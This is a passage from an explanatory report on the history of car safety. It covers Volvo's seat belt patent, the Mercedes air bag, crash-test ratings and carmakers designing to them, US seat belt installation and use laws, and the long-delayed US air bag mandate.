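Even growing demand might not have made belts standard. A carmaker can make money on an option that one customer in seven wants, because only that customer pays for it. To put belts in every car, Ford would have had to charge the other six as well or bear the cost itself.

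## Early adopters: Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and the effect of crash ratings

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo made seat belts standard, which Ford had avoided doing. According to a Volvo release kept by the Volvo Owners Club, the PV544 and Amazon models for the Nordic market were the first cars with standard three-point belts. Mercedes-Benz, the German luxury brand, was more cautious with air bags, offering them as an option from December 1980 but not making them standard in all its cars until 1992.

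### Volvo's belt and the open patent

Nils Bohlin, who designed the belt, had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab before Volvo hired him as a safety engineer in 1958, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. The few belts then on sale ran either across the hips or diagonally across the chest. A lap belt lets the upper body swing forward, and a diagonal strap alone can let the hips slide out underneath. Bohlin used both straps and anchored them low beside the seat, in a V pointing at the floor, so that the belt stayed in place under load. He also wanted it to be simple, because most people buckle up with one hand, as CAR magazine's *Volvo celebrates golden anniversary* reports.

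Other designers had already tried combining lap and chest straps, and it was not certain that Bohlin would get a patent, according to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*. When he did, Volvo let any carmaker use the design for free. Volvo gave up license fees, but perhaps not much money, because few carmakers wanted to install belts in 1959, and those that did could have chosen a simpler one. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* credits the decision with establishing Volvo as a leader in safety.

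Volvo collected evidence too. Bohlin helped run teams that investigated accidents, and in 1967 he studied 28,000 of them, according to SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention*. Ford's 1955 comparison was far smaller.

Volvo Cars says in *A heritage of safety innovations* that the free patent has saved more than one million lives, and in *3-point safety belt from Volvo* that the belt has saved "many hundreds of thousands". NHTSA independently estimated in 2024 that half a century of safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in the United States in 2019, about half of them through seat belts (cited in Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026, *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*). At 20,000 lives a year, belts would save a million Americans in fifty years. Americans wore belts much less in earlier decades,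 but other countries add to the total, so a million lives saved worldwide is plausible for seat belts.

That claim is much less plausible for Volvo's decision to make the patent free. If Volvo had charged for the design, other carmakers could have paid, used a different belt or waited for the patent to expire. The decision saved only the lives that would have been lost under those alternatives.

### The Mercedes air bag

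By the mid-1960s Mercedes-Benz was building cars with crumple zones, sections at the front and rear that fold in a crash while a rigid cabin keeps its shape. A crumple zone is part of the body, so buyers cannot decline it. In 1978 the company began offering anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, as an option on its largest car, the S-Class. It later introduced the air bag as an option on the S-Class too.

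*Mercedes-Benz Safety* (Clark 2011), a history on a site for Mercedes enthusiasts, dates the company's air bag research to 1966. Early American air bags used compressed gas and sometimes injured people. Mercedes chose a chemical propellant and designed the bag to work with a seat belt.

The option, which included a device that tightened the front passenger's belt in a crash, cost DM 1,525.50. That was 2.5% of the price of a 500 SEL, the most expensive S-Class sedan, and 2.1% of the price of the coupé with the same engine. It would have added almost 13% to the price of a DM 12,000 car. In the first year, 2,636 customers bought the option, which brought in about DM 4 million, a small return on more than a decade of research.

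### Why these two companies

Rich buyers help to explain why Mercedes offered the air bag, since few people who can afford a 500 SEL will balk at paying 2.5% more. Volvo's belt came in an ordinary family car, so rich buyers do not explain it. Volvo's reputation for safety does not explain it either, because the belt helped to create that reputation. Once Volvo had that reputation, it had more to lose by selling an unsafe car.

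Both companies employed engineers who had spent years on crash protection and could argue for it within the company. Ford had also done crash research but still dropped its safety campaign, so expertise was not enough without managers who would persist despite disappointing sales.

Home-market rules explain little of this early adoption, since Swedish law did not require Volvo's belt in 1959 and German law did not require the air bag. German drivers were not demanding protection either. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), describes how long it took to persuade them to wear belts. Clark says, however, that American plans to require automatic protection in all cars from 1969 gave the Mercedes research added impetus. The air bag was therefore voluntary, but its development was partly a response to a mandate the company expected.

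Two successful companies cannot settle which reason mattered most. Nash also adopted belts early, ten years before Volvo, and its customers left them unused.

The air bag reached cheaper cars in stages. Mercedes offered it on every model from 1982, and by 1994 air bags for the driver and front passenger were standard. According to LA Car, Mercedes had developed the system with the parts maker Bosch. A supplier has an incentive to sell the same technology to other carmakers. Laws later required belts and air bags in all new American cars. Meanwhile, public crash tests had given makers of ordinary cars a commercial reason to improve safety.

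### How crash ratings work

NHTSA began its New Car Assessment Program in 1978. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, started rating cars in 1995. Euro NCAP, the European program, published its first results in 1997.

All three choose a type of crash to reproduce, then crash a car at a fixed speed with dummies inside. NHTSA's frontal test runs at 35 mph, which is equivalent to a head-on collision between two similar cars each traveling at 35 mph, according to Motor1's *New car crash test ratings*. Instruments record what happens to each dummy's head, neck, chest and other parts of the body. IIHS also measures how far the car's structure pushes into the cabin.

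The testers convert these measurements into a grade. IIHS rates each test good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives its Top Safety Pick awards to cars that reach a minimum grade in every required test. NHTSA and Euro NCAP award up to five stars. Since 2006 carmakers have had to show NHTSA's ratings on the window stickers of new cars sold in the United States, according to AAA's *Safety Ratings*.

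A crash rating lets buyers judge a safety feature before they pay for it. In Shapiro's model, if buyers can rarely check a feature, its price premium must be far above its cost to keep the seller honest. If buyers can judge the quality before buying, the premium only has to cover the cost.

The ratings don't account for a car's weight, because hitting a fixed barrier is like hitting a car of equal weight. A small car with five stars can therefore still fare badly in a collision with a large pickup. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, see a benefit in leaving weight out. Heavy cars protect their own occupants but endanger people in other cars, so a rating that rewarded weight would encourage harm to others. They estimate that under such a rating, every 100 pounds added to the average car on the road would lead buyers to choose cars 7 pounds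 heavier.

### Designing to the test

IIHS introduced its small-overlap test in 2012, after investigating why people were still dying in cars that did well in its older frontal test. The car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front, so the impact misses the main structure that would otherwise absorb it. Toyota's RAV4, which had five stars from Euro NCAP, got the lowest grade, as Carsales' *Poor crash safety rating for new RAV4* reported.

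Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). But IIHS had run the small overlap test only on the driver's side. When it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, one would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door opened.

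IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that was faster. Some difference between the sides is also natural, because the supports for the steering wheel and pedals can strengthen the driver's side. But the RAV4 protected both sides well in the older moderate-overlap test. Other organizations run that test on the opposite side in countries that drive on the left. Nobody else ran the small-overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to protect the passenger in that kind of crash.

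Toyota replied that the new tests were severe and went beyond federal standards, according to Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*. The program was meant to go beyond those standards. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller thought a different material and a few extra millimeters of thickness would probably solve the problem. IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and in one later round five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

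### Whether ratings sell cars

Duong and Scott estimate that a Top Safety Pick award raises demand for a model by about 11%, based on new cars registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019. Because safer cars may also be better in other ways, they separated out the award's effect by using changes in the IIHS criteria. The criteria change from year to year, so the same test results can earn the award one year but not the next. The estimate includes the effect of any advertising that followed an award.

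Suppose a carmaker sells 50,000 cars of one model at a profit of $2,000 each. An 11% increase in sales would mean 5,500 more cars sold and $11 million more profit, enough to spend almost $200 on improving every car. Some of those sales come from rivals, so the advantage shrinks as rivals win the award too. But by then, a carmaker that removes the feature risks losing the award and its customers.

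Other evidence is weaker or supports the opposite conclusion. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) describes an IIHS survey of managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after the small-overlap results for small SUVs in May 2013. Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise in sales of the Forester, which had done well in the test, while Jeep dealers reported a 2% fall for the Patriot, which had done badly. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* quotes the institute's president as concluding that "safety sells." But sales of all Subaru models rose 11%, so either the Forester's rating helped the whole brand, as IIHS believed, or Subaru was growing anyway.

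*Crash test dummies*, a study of IIHS tests broadcast on the NBC program *Dateline*, found no effect on market shares or stock prices. Many drivers also pay little attention to ratings. In a survey reported in YouGov's *Are you able to name what's factored in a car's safety rating?*, 59% of American respondents were unsure of their own car's NHTSA rating. An award is easier to advertise than a set of test scores, which may be why Duong and Scott found a larger effect.

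### Lives saved by ratings

Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, estimate that its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. They compared death rates in cars rated good with those in lower-rated cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had never risen.

| IIHS test | Introduced | Estimated lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap, front | 1995 | 24,920 |
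| Side | 2003 | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 |

The total is probably too high because the researchers credited IIHS with every increase in the share of good ratings, although government tests, new laws and ordinary engineering progress were also making cars safer. They tried to allow for this by leaving out some cars that lacked air bags or stability control. NHTSA faced the same difficulty and did not credit any lives saved to ratings programs after the first few years of its own program.

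The small-overlap estimate seems especially likely to be too high. It is based on the assumption that a good rating cuts the risk of death by 20% for people who wear belts and 25% for those who do not. An earlier IIHS study, which also allowed for differences between drivers, found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Using 12% instead would cut the driver's-side estimate by about half. That would still be well over a thousand lives saved, so carmakers' changes improved protection in real crashes as well as test results.

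### What the ratings require now

A rating loses its value once nearly every car gets the top grade. IIHS dropped its roof test in 2022 for this reason, and it keeps making its awards harder to win. In 2025 a car could earn the basic award with an acceptable grade for protecting back-seat passengers in a frontal crash, but the 2026 award requires a good grade, according to IIHS (2026). The higher award, Top Safety Pick+, now also requires a good grade for avoiding pedestrians and at least an acceptable grade in a new test of automatic braking at up to 43 mph. The braking system must be standard for either award.

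Carmakers still respond to these changes. The Nissan Kicks rated poor for back-seat protection until Nissan altered its rear belts. IIHS (2026) reported in October that Kicks built after June 2026 rate good. The awards also go to many cars outside the luxury market. By March, 63 vehicles had won an award, and the cheapest winner of the higher award, the Kia K4, started at $22,290.

Euro NCAP introduced a rating system in 2026 that scores cars on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets the threshold for five stars at 80% in each category, so apart from a small allowance, a high score in one cannot make up for a low score in another. For 2026, Euro NCAP lowered the threshold to 60% for safe driving and 70% for crash avoidance. Hesse (2026) reports in *Euro NCAP 2026* that nine of the ten cars in a new batch earned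 five stars in November. Either carmakers had prepared well or the temporary thresholds were too easy.

NHTSA has moved more slowly. It planned to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance features to its program for 2026 models but postponed the changes by a year (NHTSA, 2025). A group representing nearly all major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published its pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). The first pedestrian test results came in September 2026, when 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*.

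NHTSA reports pedestrian protection separately, as a pass or fail. Buyers can ignore that result because the benefit goes to someone else. Euro NCAP counts pedestrian protection toward the overall rating, so a carmaker that neglects it can lose a star that its customers care about.

Carmakers can also sell cars without a good rating. By March 2026 no minicar, minivan or small pickup had won an IIHS award for the year, often because of poor back-seat protection, but these vehicles were all still legal to sell.

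## Requiring a feature and requiring its use: seat belts in the United States

Federal law required seat belts in new American cars from 1968. The rule met little resistance because carmakers were already fitting belts as standard. No state required adults to wear them until almost 17 years later, and in the meantime most Americans left their belts unbuckled.

### State laws and the carmakers' decision

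Illinois passed the first state law about seat belts in 1955. Time's *Autos* reported that the law required new cars to have attachment points but not the belts themselves. Wisconsin then required belts for the two outer front seats, starting with 1962 models. The text in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Chapter 448* (1963) made it illegal to buy or sell such a car without belts, so a buyer could not legally decline them.

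The law had a large effect on what people bought. *Study Seat Belts Wisconsin Automobile Accidents* found belts in 86.1% of Wisconsin's 1962 and 1963 cars, against 22.7% of out-of-state cars from the same years. Demand grew slowly elsewhere. According to Automotive Fleet's *Fleets Go for Seat Belts*, Chevrolet and Ford were installing belts at the factory in about 20% of their standard-sized cars by 1963. Dealers and service stations added more.

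Early that year Studebaker, a small carmaker, made belts standard and added their cost to the price of the car. It would remove them and deduct the cost for any buyer who asked, but its president said hardly anyone did. Yet most buyers went without belts when they had to order them, so many probably had no strong view and took whatever came with the car.

Ford reportedly proposed to the Automobile Manufacturers Association that belts go into every car. Automotive Fleet put the cost to the industry at $75 million a year, or roughly $10 a car, and reported that some rivals thought Ford wanted to offset bad publicity about its auto racing. If the manufacturers had all agreed to install belts, none would have risked losing buyers to a cheaper car without them.

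By August 1963, American manufacturers had decided to make seat belts standard, according to a New Zealand newspaper article, Press' *Safety Belts In Cars* (1963). Fifteen states and the District of Columbia had passed laws requiring their installation by about then, though many were not yet in force. A carmaker that held out would have had to build cars with belts for some states and without them for others. The decision was voluntary in most of the country, but state laws had made it much easier.

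Lewis (1965), in *Report From the Editor*, wrote that rear belts would become standard next, at Chrysler that April and at Ford and American Motors on their 1966 models. Prices would rise by $15 to $23, but buyers could still order a car without the front and rear belts.

Congress first regulated the quality of seat belts. The number of belt makers had grown from eight to about 84 in seven years, and Time reported that one advertised a strength of 6,000 pounds for belts that snapped in a 15 mph collision. Even engineers at a testing laboratory misjudged one belt, approving it by eye before finding that every sample failed at under 3,000 pounds. A 1963 federal law ordered standards for belts, and the Commerce Department issued them a year later in the Federal Register as *Standards for Seat Belts for Use in Motor Vehicles* (1964). They essentially matched those of the Society of Automotive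 Engineers, a professional body.

### The 1966 Act

The General Services Administration, which bought about 60,000 cars a year for the federal government, also put pressure on carmakers. It required 17 safety features on its 1966 cars, after the manufacturers' association persuaded it to soften its demands. Time reported that the industry then made about six of them standard on all models and raised prices by an average of $60. Government cars were less than 1% of the market, so these orders alone cannot explain the change, and Congress was also pressing carmakers at the time.

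Senator Abraham Ribicoff held hearings on car safety in 1965, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader. After the press found out, the company's president, James Roche, apologized to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The affair hurt the industry just as Congress was considering a safety law.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which became law on September 9, 1966, gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars and made it illegal to sell a car that failed them. Congress told regulators to base the first standards on existing ones, which saved time. Regulators proposed a set in December 1966, issued it in February 1967 and brought it into force on January 1, 1968, according to NHTSA.

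Carmakers were already meeting parts of these standards. The steering column rules, for example, closely followed the government's purchasing requirements, and every 1967 car that General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors built in the United States or Canada had a column that gave way in a crash. The belt standard added more, since it required shoulder belts as well as lap belts, according to the motoring club AAA Northeast. Buyers could also no longer refuse the belts.

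### How few people wore belts

Early evidence that installing seat belts would not be enough came from Wisconsin. Although 86.1% of the state's 1962 and 1963 cars had belts, only 25.8% of the people in those cars were using them, partly because few cars had belts in the back.

Seat belt use stayed low after the federal rule. The national rate was 19% in 1985, according to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026). In state surveys from 1983 to 1997, use averaged 30% in states that did not require it and ranged from 4% to 59%, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003). This average is higher partly because it includes later years and gives small states the same weight as large ones.

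Advertising made little difference. According to the University of Illinois Archives, the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public service advertisements, promoted seat belts from 1961 to 1974, but by the 1980s about 15% of Americans said they used them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a 1978 survey in which people who seldom wore belts called them confining, bothersome and uncomfortable, and many thought they were dangerous.

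### The ignition interlock

Regulators next tried using warnings to get people to wear their belts. From January 1972, carmakers had to install either passive restraints or a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if the driver or front passenger was unbelted. Nearly all chose the light and buzzer. Drivers soon learned to silence the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or knotting it.

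NHTSA therefore required an ignition interlock on 1974 models. The engine would start only if the driver sat down and then pulled out or latched the belt. The table shows the results of a 1975 study of drivers at 138 sites, as reported by the Transportation Research Board.

| Model year | System | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | None | 23% |
| 1972 | Buzzer and light | 25% |
| 1973 | Buzzer and light | 28% |
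| 1974 | Interlock | 59% |

A separate study in 19 cities found 67% use in cars with interlocks, but the rate fell as owners disconnected them.

NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. In its one trial, which used rental cars, 56% of drivers with an interlock wore belts, compared with about 50% of those with a buzzer and 23% of those with neither. The trial made buzzers look far more effective than they were, because people seldom tamper with a rented car. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

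With the interlock, drivers could not idle the engine or move a car a few feet without buckling up, and the public had little preparation for it. In October 1974, fourteen months after the rule took effect, Congress ended it with a law that barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or accepting them as a way to meet a standard. The law also limited buzzers to eight seconds.

The White House file on the law, *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), shows that the National Transportation Safety Board opposed the section on belts but thought the rest of the bill outweighed it. Other sections required manufacturers to repair safety defects for free and barred dealers from removing required safety equipment, except interlocks and buzzers.

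The short reminder that replaced the interlock had little effect on belt use. Researchers watching drivers leave a rental lot at the Phoenix airport found that 13.1% of those whose cars had the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those whose cars did not. The restrictions were still in the U.S. Code (2009) 35 years later, and Congress did not rewrite them until 2012.

### State use laws

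In December 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear seat belts. Its law covered the front seats and carried a $50 fine. Australia and several European countries had passed such laws in the 1970s, but many Americans saw wearing a belt as a private choice. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, quotes a 1964 letter whose writer argued that a person who risks only his own life should decide for himself. In a 1984 Gallup poll that Maheshri and Winston cite, nearly two-thirds of respondents opposed laws requiring belt use.

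Carmakers lobbied hard for the laws because a federal rule that year would drop its requirement for air bags or automatic belts if enough states passed such laws. By 1992, when the industry's lobbying group closed, state laws covered 93% of the population. Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon had repealed their laws and then reinstated them.

Most states began with secondary enforcement, which lets police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Under primary enforcement, police can stop a car for the belt violation alone. Cohen and Einav estimated that a secondary law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and a primary law by about 22. They compared changes in belt use within each state with changes elsewhere over the same years, so lasting differences between states do not explain the result.

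Enforcement became stricter as people got used to the laws. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, count 21 states that moved from secondary to primary enforcement between 1998 and 2019. By May 2025, 35 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). New Hampshire still lets adults ride unbelted, which leaves 14 states with secondary laws, although NHTSA counts 15.

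Nationally, 91.3% of adults in front seats wore seat belts during the day in 2025, up from 58% in the first such survey in 1994. Polson, Werth and Enriquez describe that first survey in *The National Occupant Protection Use Survey*. The 2025 rate was 91.9% in states with primary laws and 88.7% in the others, a gap of 3.2 points, down from 11 in 2002. Use is lower in pickup trucks, at 85.6%, and NHTSA's *Occupant Restraint Use in 2025* (2026) also found lower use in back seats.

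The few people who go without belts account for many of the deaths. In 2024 about 9% of front-seat occupants were unbelted by day, but they made up 39.7% of those killed. Their death rate was nearly seven times that of people with belts. NHTSA estimates that a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, which alone would make the death rate without belts less than twice as high. The remaining difference suggests that people who refuse belts also have more crashes, or worse ones.

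### Whether belts make drivers careless

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules could fail because drivers respond to them. Hurrying saves a driver time but increases the risk of injury. A seat belt reduces the expected injury, so the driver may go faster or take more chances. Peltzman compared trends before and after the 1968 federal standards and concluded that the standards had not reduced total deaths once he counted pedestrians.

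Drivers would have to change their driving a lot to offset the full benefit of seat belts. If a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, belted drivers would have to crash about 80% more often, at the same severity, to cancel the benefit to themselves. A smaller increase would cancel the total benefit if the extra crashes also killed more pedestrians.

Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists can test the theory, because a driver's belt can affect them only by changing how the driver behaves. Cohen and Einav found no significant link between belt use and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Some earlier studies had found a link, but people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by studying changes in belt use caused by state laws.

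They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives, depending on how the effect is calculated. The government had predicted 5,536. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 and found that primary laws cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9%. The estimates for secondary laws were smaller and depended on the statistical method.

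This is strong evidence against a full offset, but a partial offset is still possible. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year in Cohen and Einav's data, so a rise of a few percent would be hard to detect. Anderson and colleagues found more deaths outside cars in some versions of their analysis, but not in their main results. Extra risk-taking could also harm the belted drivers, which would help explain why the laws saved fewer lives than the government expected.

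### The dispute over methods

Maheshri and Winston argue that most research on car safety cannot measure the effect of a belt on real driving. Crash tests leave out drivers' behavior. Police reports cover only people who crashed, although a driver's risk of death has two parts:

chance of death = chance of a crash × chance of death in that crash.

Reports can help estimate the second part but cannot show whether belts change the first. They also cannot easily separate the effect of belts from the habits of the people who choose to wear them. Maheshri and Winston prefer studies of whole states, including Cohen and Einav's, because these also reflect drivers who never crashed.

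Their objection to police data is sound, but they overstate the size of the error. They contrast estimates of 40 to 60% from crash tests and police reports with estimates of about 10% or less from state data. Most of the higher estimates measure how much a belt reduces its wearer's risk, while most of the lower ones measure how much a law reduces deaths among all occupants, and a law changes only some people's behavior. If a primary law raised use from 30% to 52% and belts cut each wearer's risk by 45%, total deaths would fall by only about 11%. The gap to explain is therefore between 11% and the 5 to 9% that Anderson and colleagues found.

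Careless driving could explain that gap. Another possible explanation is that the first drivers to obey the law may be cautious people who were less likely to crash anyway. The high death rate among people who still don't wear seat belts fits this second explanation.

Maheshri and Winston also argue that states passed use laws too early, because for many motorists the bother of wearing a belt outweighed the benefit. By Cohen and Einav's estimate, an extra percentage point of use in the mid-1990s meant about 2.6 million new wearers and 136 fewer deaths a year, or one life for every 19,000 people. If a life is worth $3 million, an illustrative figure, the benefit is almost $160 per person a year, or about 50 cents an hour for someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car, not counting injuries prevented. Some people would have paid more than that to avoid wearing a belt. But those who disliked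 belts most could still ignore the law, and about a third of motorists did. Maheshri and Winston themselves see little evidence that many people are worse off for wearing belts today, so much of the early bother may have come from not being used to them.

### Why belts needed two mandates

In 1963, installing seat belts cost a carmaker roughly $10 per car, which it could add to the price. There were few carmakers, regulators could inspect their cars, and a common rule meant that none lost customers to a cheaper rival. But carmakers could not make anyone buckle up. Drivers had to take that trouble themselves on every trip, and on almost every trip they saw no benefit.

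The interlock was meant to solve both problems through the carmaker. It worked better than advertising or buzzers, but it forced an unpopular habit on drivers all at once, and they complained to Congress. Laws requiring belt use placed a similar burden on drivers but were easier to tolerate, because someone who hated belts could risk a fine, and most states waited years before allowing police to stop a car for a belt violation alone.

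Requiring belts in cars before requiring people to wear them also helped. Cars stay on the road for many years, so a use law in 1964 would have applied to millions of vehicles without belts. By 1984 nearly every car had them, and a state could increase belt use without requiring anyone to buy new equipment.

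## A mandate delayed for two decades: air bags

Regulators had failed to get enough people to wear seat belts, and air bags offered a way to protect those who wouldn't. In July 1969 the US government proposed to require passive restraints in new cars from January 1972. By 1983 regulators had issued about 60 notices that imposed, amended or withdrew the requirement, according to Justice White's Supreme Court opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm Mut. Auto* (1983), known as *State Farm*. The final deadline for air bags was September 1998.

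In most designs, sensors detect a sudden deceleration and send a current to an inflator, which burns propellant to produce gas. The gas fills the driver's bag in about thirty milliseconds, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*.

### General Motors' first air bags

In 1970 GM told the government it would offer air bags as an option and make them standard on all its cars by 1975. Three years later it cut its planned production of cars with air bags for 1974 and 1975 from 1 million to 150,000, blaming tooling problems and the government's rulemaking, according to *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, another chapter of the 1982 background paper for Congress. GM then equipped its factories to make 100,000 of these cars a year, but built 10,321 in three years, about 3% of capacity.

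GM's air bag option cost from $181 on a 1974 Buick to $300 on a 1976 Cadillac. GM blamed weak demand when it stopped production, though its officials admitted that the company had done too little to promote the bags. The *Wall Street Journal* accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales. *Invention & Technology* considers that charge bizarre because GM had spent so much on the technology. But Edward Cole, the GM president who had championed air bags, retired in 1974, just as sales began.

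GM surveyed owners of these cars in 1977. Only five of the 475 comments were complaints about dealers discouraging the purchase, according to NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984), but the survey left out anyone a dealer had talked out of buying. In an earlier survey, the most common reason owners gave for having air bags was that the car they wanted already had them. Few customers, then, went looking for air bags, but GM offered them only on large cars and did little to sell them.

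### Successive reversals

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes passive restraints from January 1972 |
| 1972 | The department sets a deadline of August 1975, which it later extends by a year |
| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends the requirement |
| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams restores it, starting with large cars in 1982 and covering all cars by 1984 |
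| 1981 | Secretary Andrew Lewis reopens the question, and NHTSA repeals the rule |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court orders NHTSA to reconsider |
| 1984 | The department issues a new rule that covers all new cars from September 1989 |
| 1991 | Congress requires air bags |

Coleman thought passive restraints were practical and affordable, but he expected the public to resist them. He negotiated a trial instead. Ford agreed to build 140,000 cars with air bags and GM 300,000, at an expected price of $100 for the whole front seat. Three insurers promised a 30% discount on medical coverage.

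Adams took office within weeks and decided that the trial was unnecessary. The agreements released the carmakers if the government issued a mandate, so they dropped out when he issued one. His choice of the stronger policy ended a trial that would have put air bags in 440,000 cars, and NHTSA repealed the mandate in 1981, before it took effect. After GM's last air bags in 1976, no company offered them to the American public until Mercedes-Benz did so on some 1984 models.

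Throughout this period, carmakers also offered to introduce passive restraints voluntarily. Each offer followed a proposed rule, and companies scaled back their plans whenever the government delayed or weakened the rule.

### Cost and reliability

In 1980 GM estimated that air bags would add $1,100 to the price of a car if the company made 100,000 sets, and $650 to $700 if it made 400,000. In 1984 NHTSA estimated $320 for the whole front seat at high volume. The economist William Nordhaus pointed out that carmakers had a strong incentive to give high estimates, which might persuade NHTSA to drop the rule. But both sides expected the cost to fall with volume, so a company that sold air bags only to the few buyers who asked for them would have had to charge much more.

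Lower insurance premiums would not have covered the cost of air bags. NHTSA estimated the savings at $76 to $158 over a car's life and the lifetime cost at $364, including fuel. For air bags to be worth buying, buyers would have had to value the protection itself enough to make up the difference.

Carmakers had good reason to worry about reliability. Ford had planned to offer air bags on its 1971 cars, but in late 1969 its chief body engineer reported that child-size dummies too close to the bag had suffered the equivalent of fatal injuries. In a 1978 survey of the public, 47% of those who opposed air bags in new cars gave as a reason their fear that a bag would inflate by mistake.

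Supporters pointed to the record of GM's air-bag cars, which by 1979 had covered more than 700 million miles. Their air bags had inflated about 200 times. Investigators knew of two failures to inflate, one of them in a car whose system a mechanic had disconnected by mistake. Five occupants had died, compared with the ten expected from accident statistics. These numbers were too small to measure how many lives air bags saved, but they suggested that the equipment usually worked.

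Survey evidence on demand for air bags was mixed. In one 1978 survey, 38% of people preferred air bags to automatic belts even if the bags cost $200 more, and 35% still did at $350 more. In another that year, support for air bags over ordinary belts fell from 47% to 14% as interviewers described their cost and performance.

### The repeal and the Supreme Court

The 1977 rule let carmakers choose between air bags and automatic belts, which wrapped around the occupant without buckling. NHTSA had expected air bags in 60% of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. NHTSA later estimated that these belts cost only $40 a car, which helps explain the choice.

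Most of the planned belts also had a buckle that let the owner detach them permanently. NHTSA concluded that the rule might not increase restraint use enough to justify its cost of about $1 billion, and repealed it.

The insurer State Farm and an insurers' association sued. In June 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring air bags alone, since the agency could stop accepting detachable belts if they did not work and keep the rest of the rule. Justice White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag and lost, and could not now defeat the rule by choosing an ineffective belt.

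Five justices also thought NHTSA had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. Once someone reattaches an automatic belt, it keeps working without being buckled on every trip, so it might help people who forget to buckle ordinary belts. The other four justices thought NHTSA had explained this decision adequately. The Court ordered NHTSA to reconsider and give proper reasons, but did not order it to require air bags.

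### The 1984 compromise and Chrysler's decision

The new rule required passive restraints in 10% of 1987 cars, 25% of 1988 cars and 40% of 1989 cars, then in every car built from September 1989. It would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws. To encourage alternatives to automatic belts, the rule counted a car with air bags as one and a half cars during the phase-in, so a company could meet the 10% target with air bags in fewer than 7% of its cars.

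Ford offered a driver's air bag on two 1986 models for $815. In 1988 Chrysler announced that it would put air bags in all its cars by 1990. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, promoted them in television commercials, although he had gone to Washington with Henry Ford II in 1970 to ask President Nixon for relief from the passive restraint rules.

Chrysler said regulation was the main reason for its decision, according to press coverage cited in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012). Ford and GM moved more slowly, arguing that customers would not pay the extra cost. But many buyers found automatic belts awkward, and both companies began replacing them with air bags.

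*Advanced Air Bags*, a critique of later air bag rules by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, reports that in 1991 Congress ordered air bags in all new cars and light trucks by September 1998. By then the law largely required what the car market was already doing, though it also covered light trucks and the front passenger's seat.

### Whether the mandate or the market spread air bags

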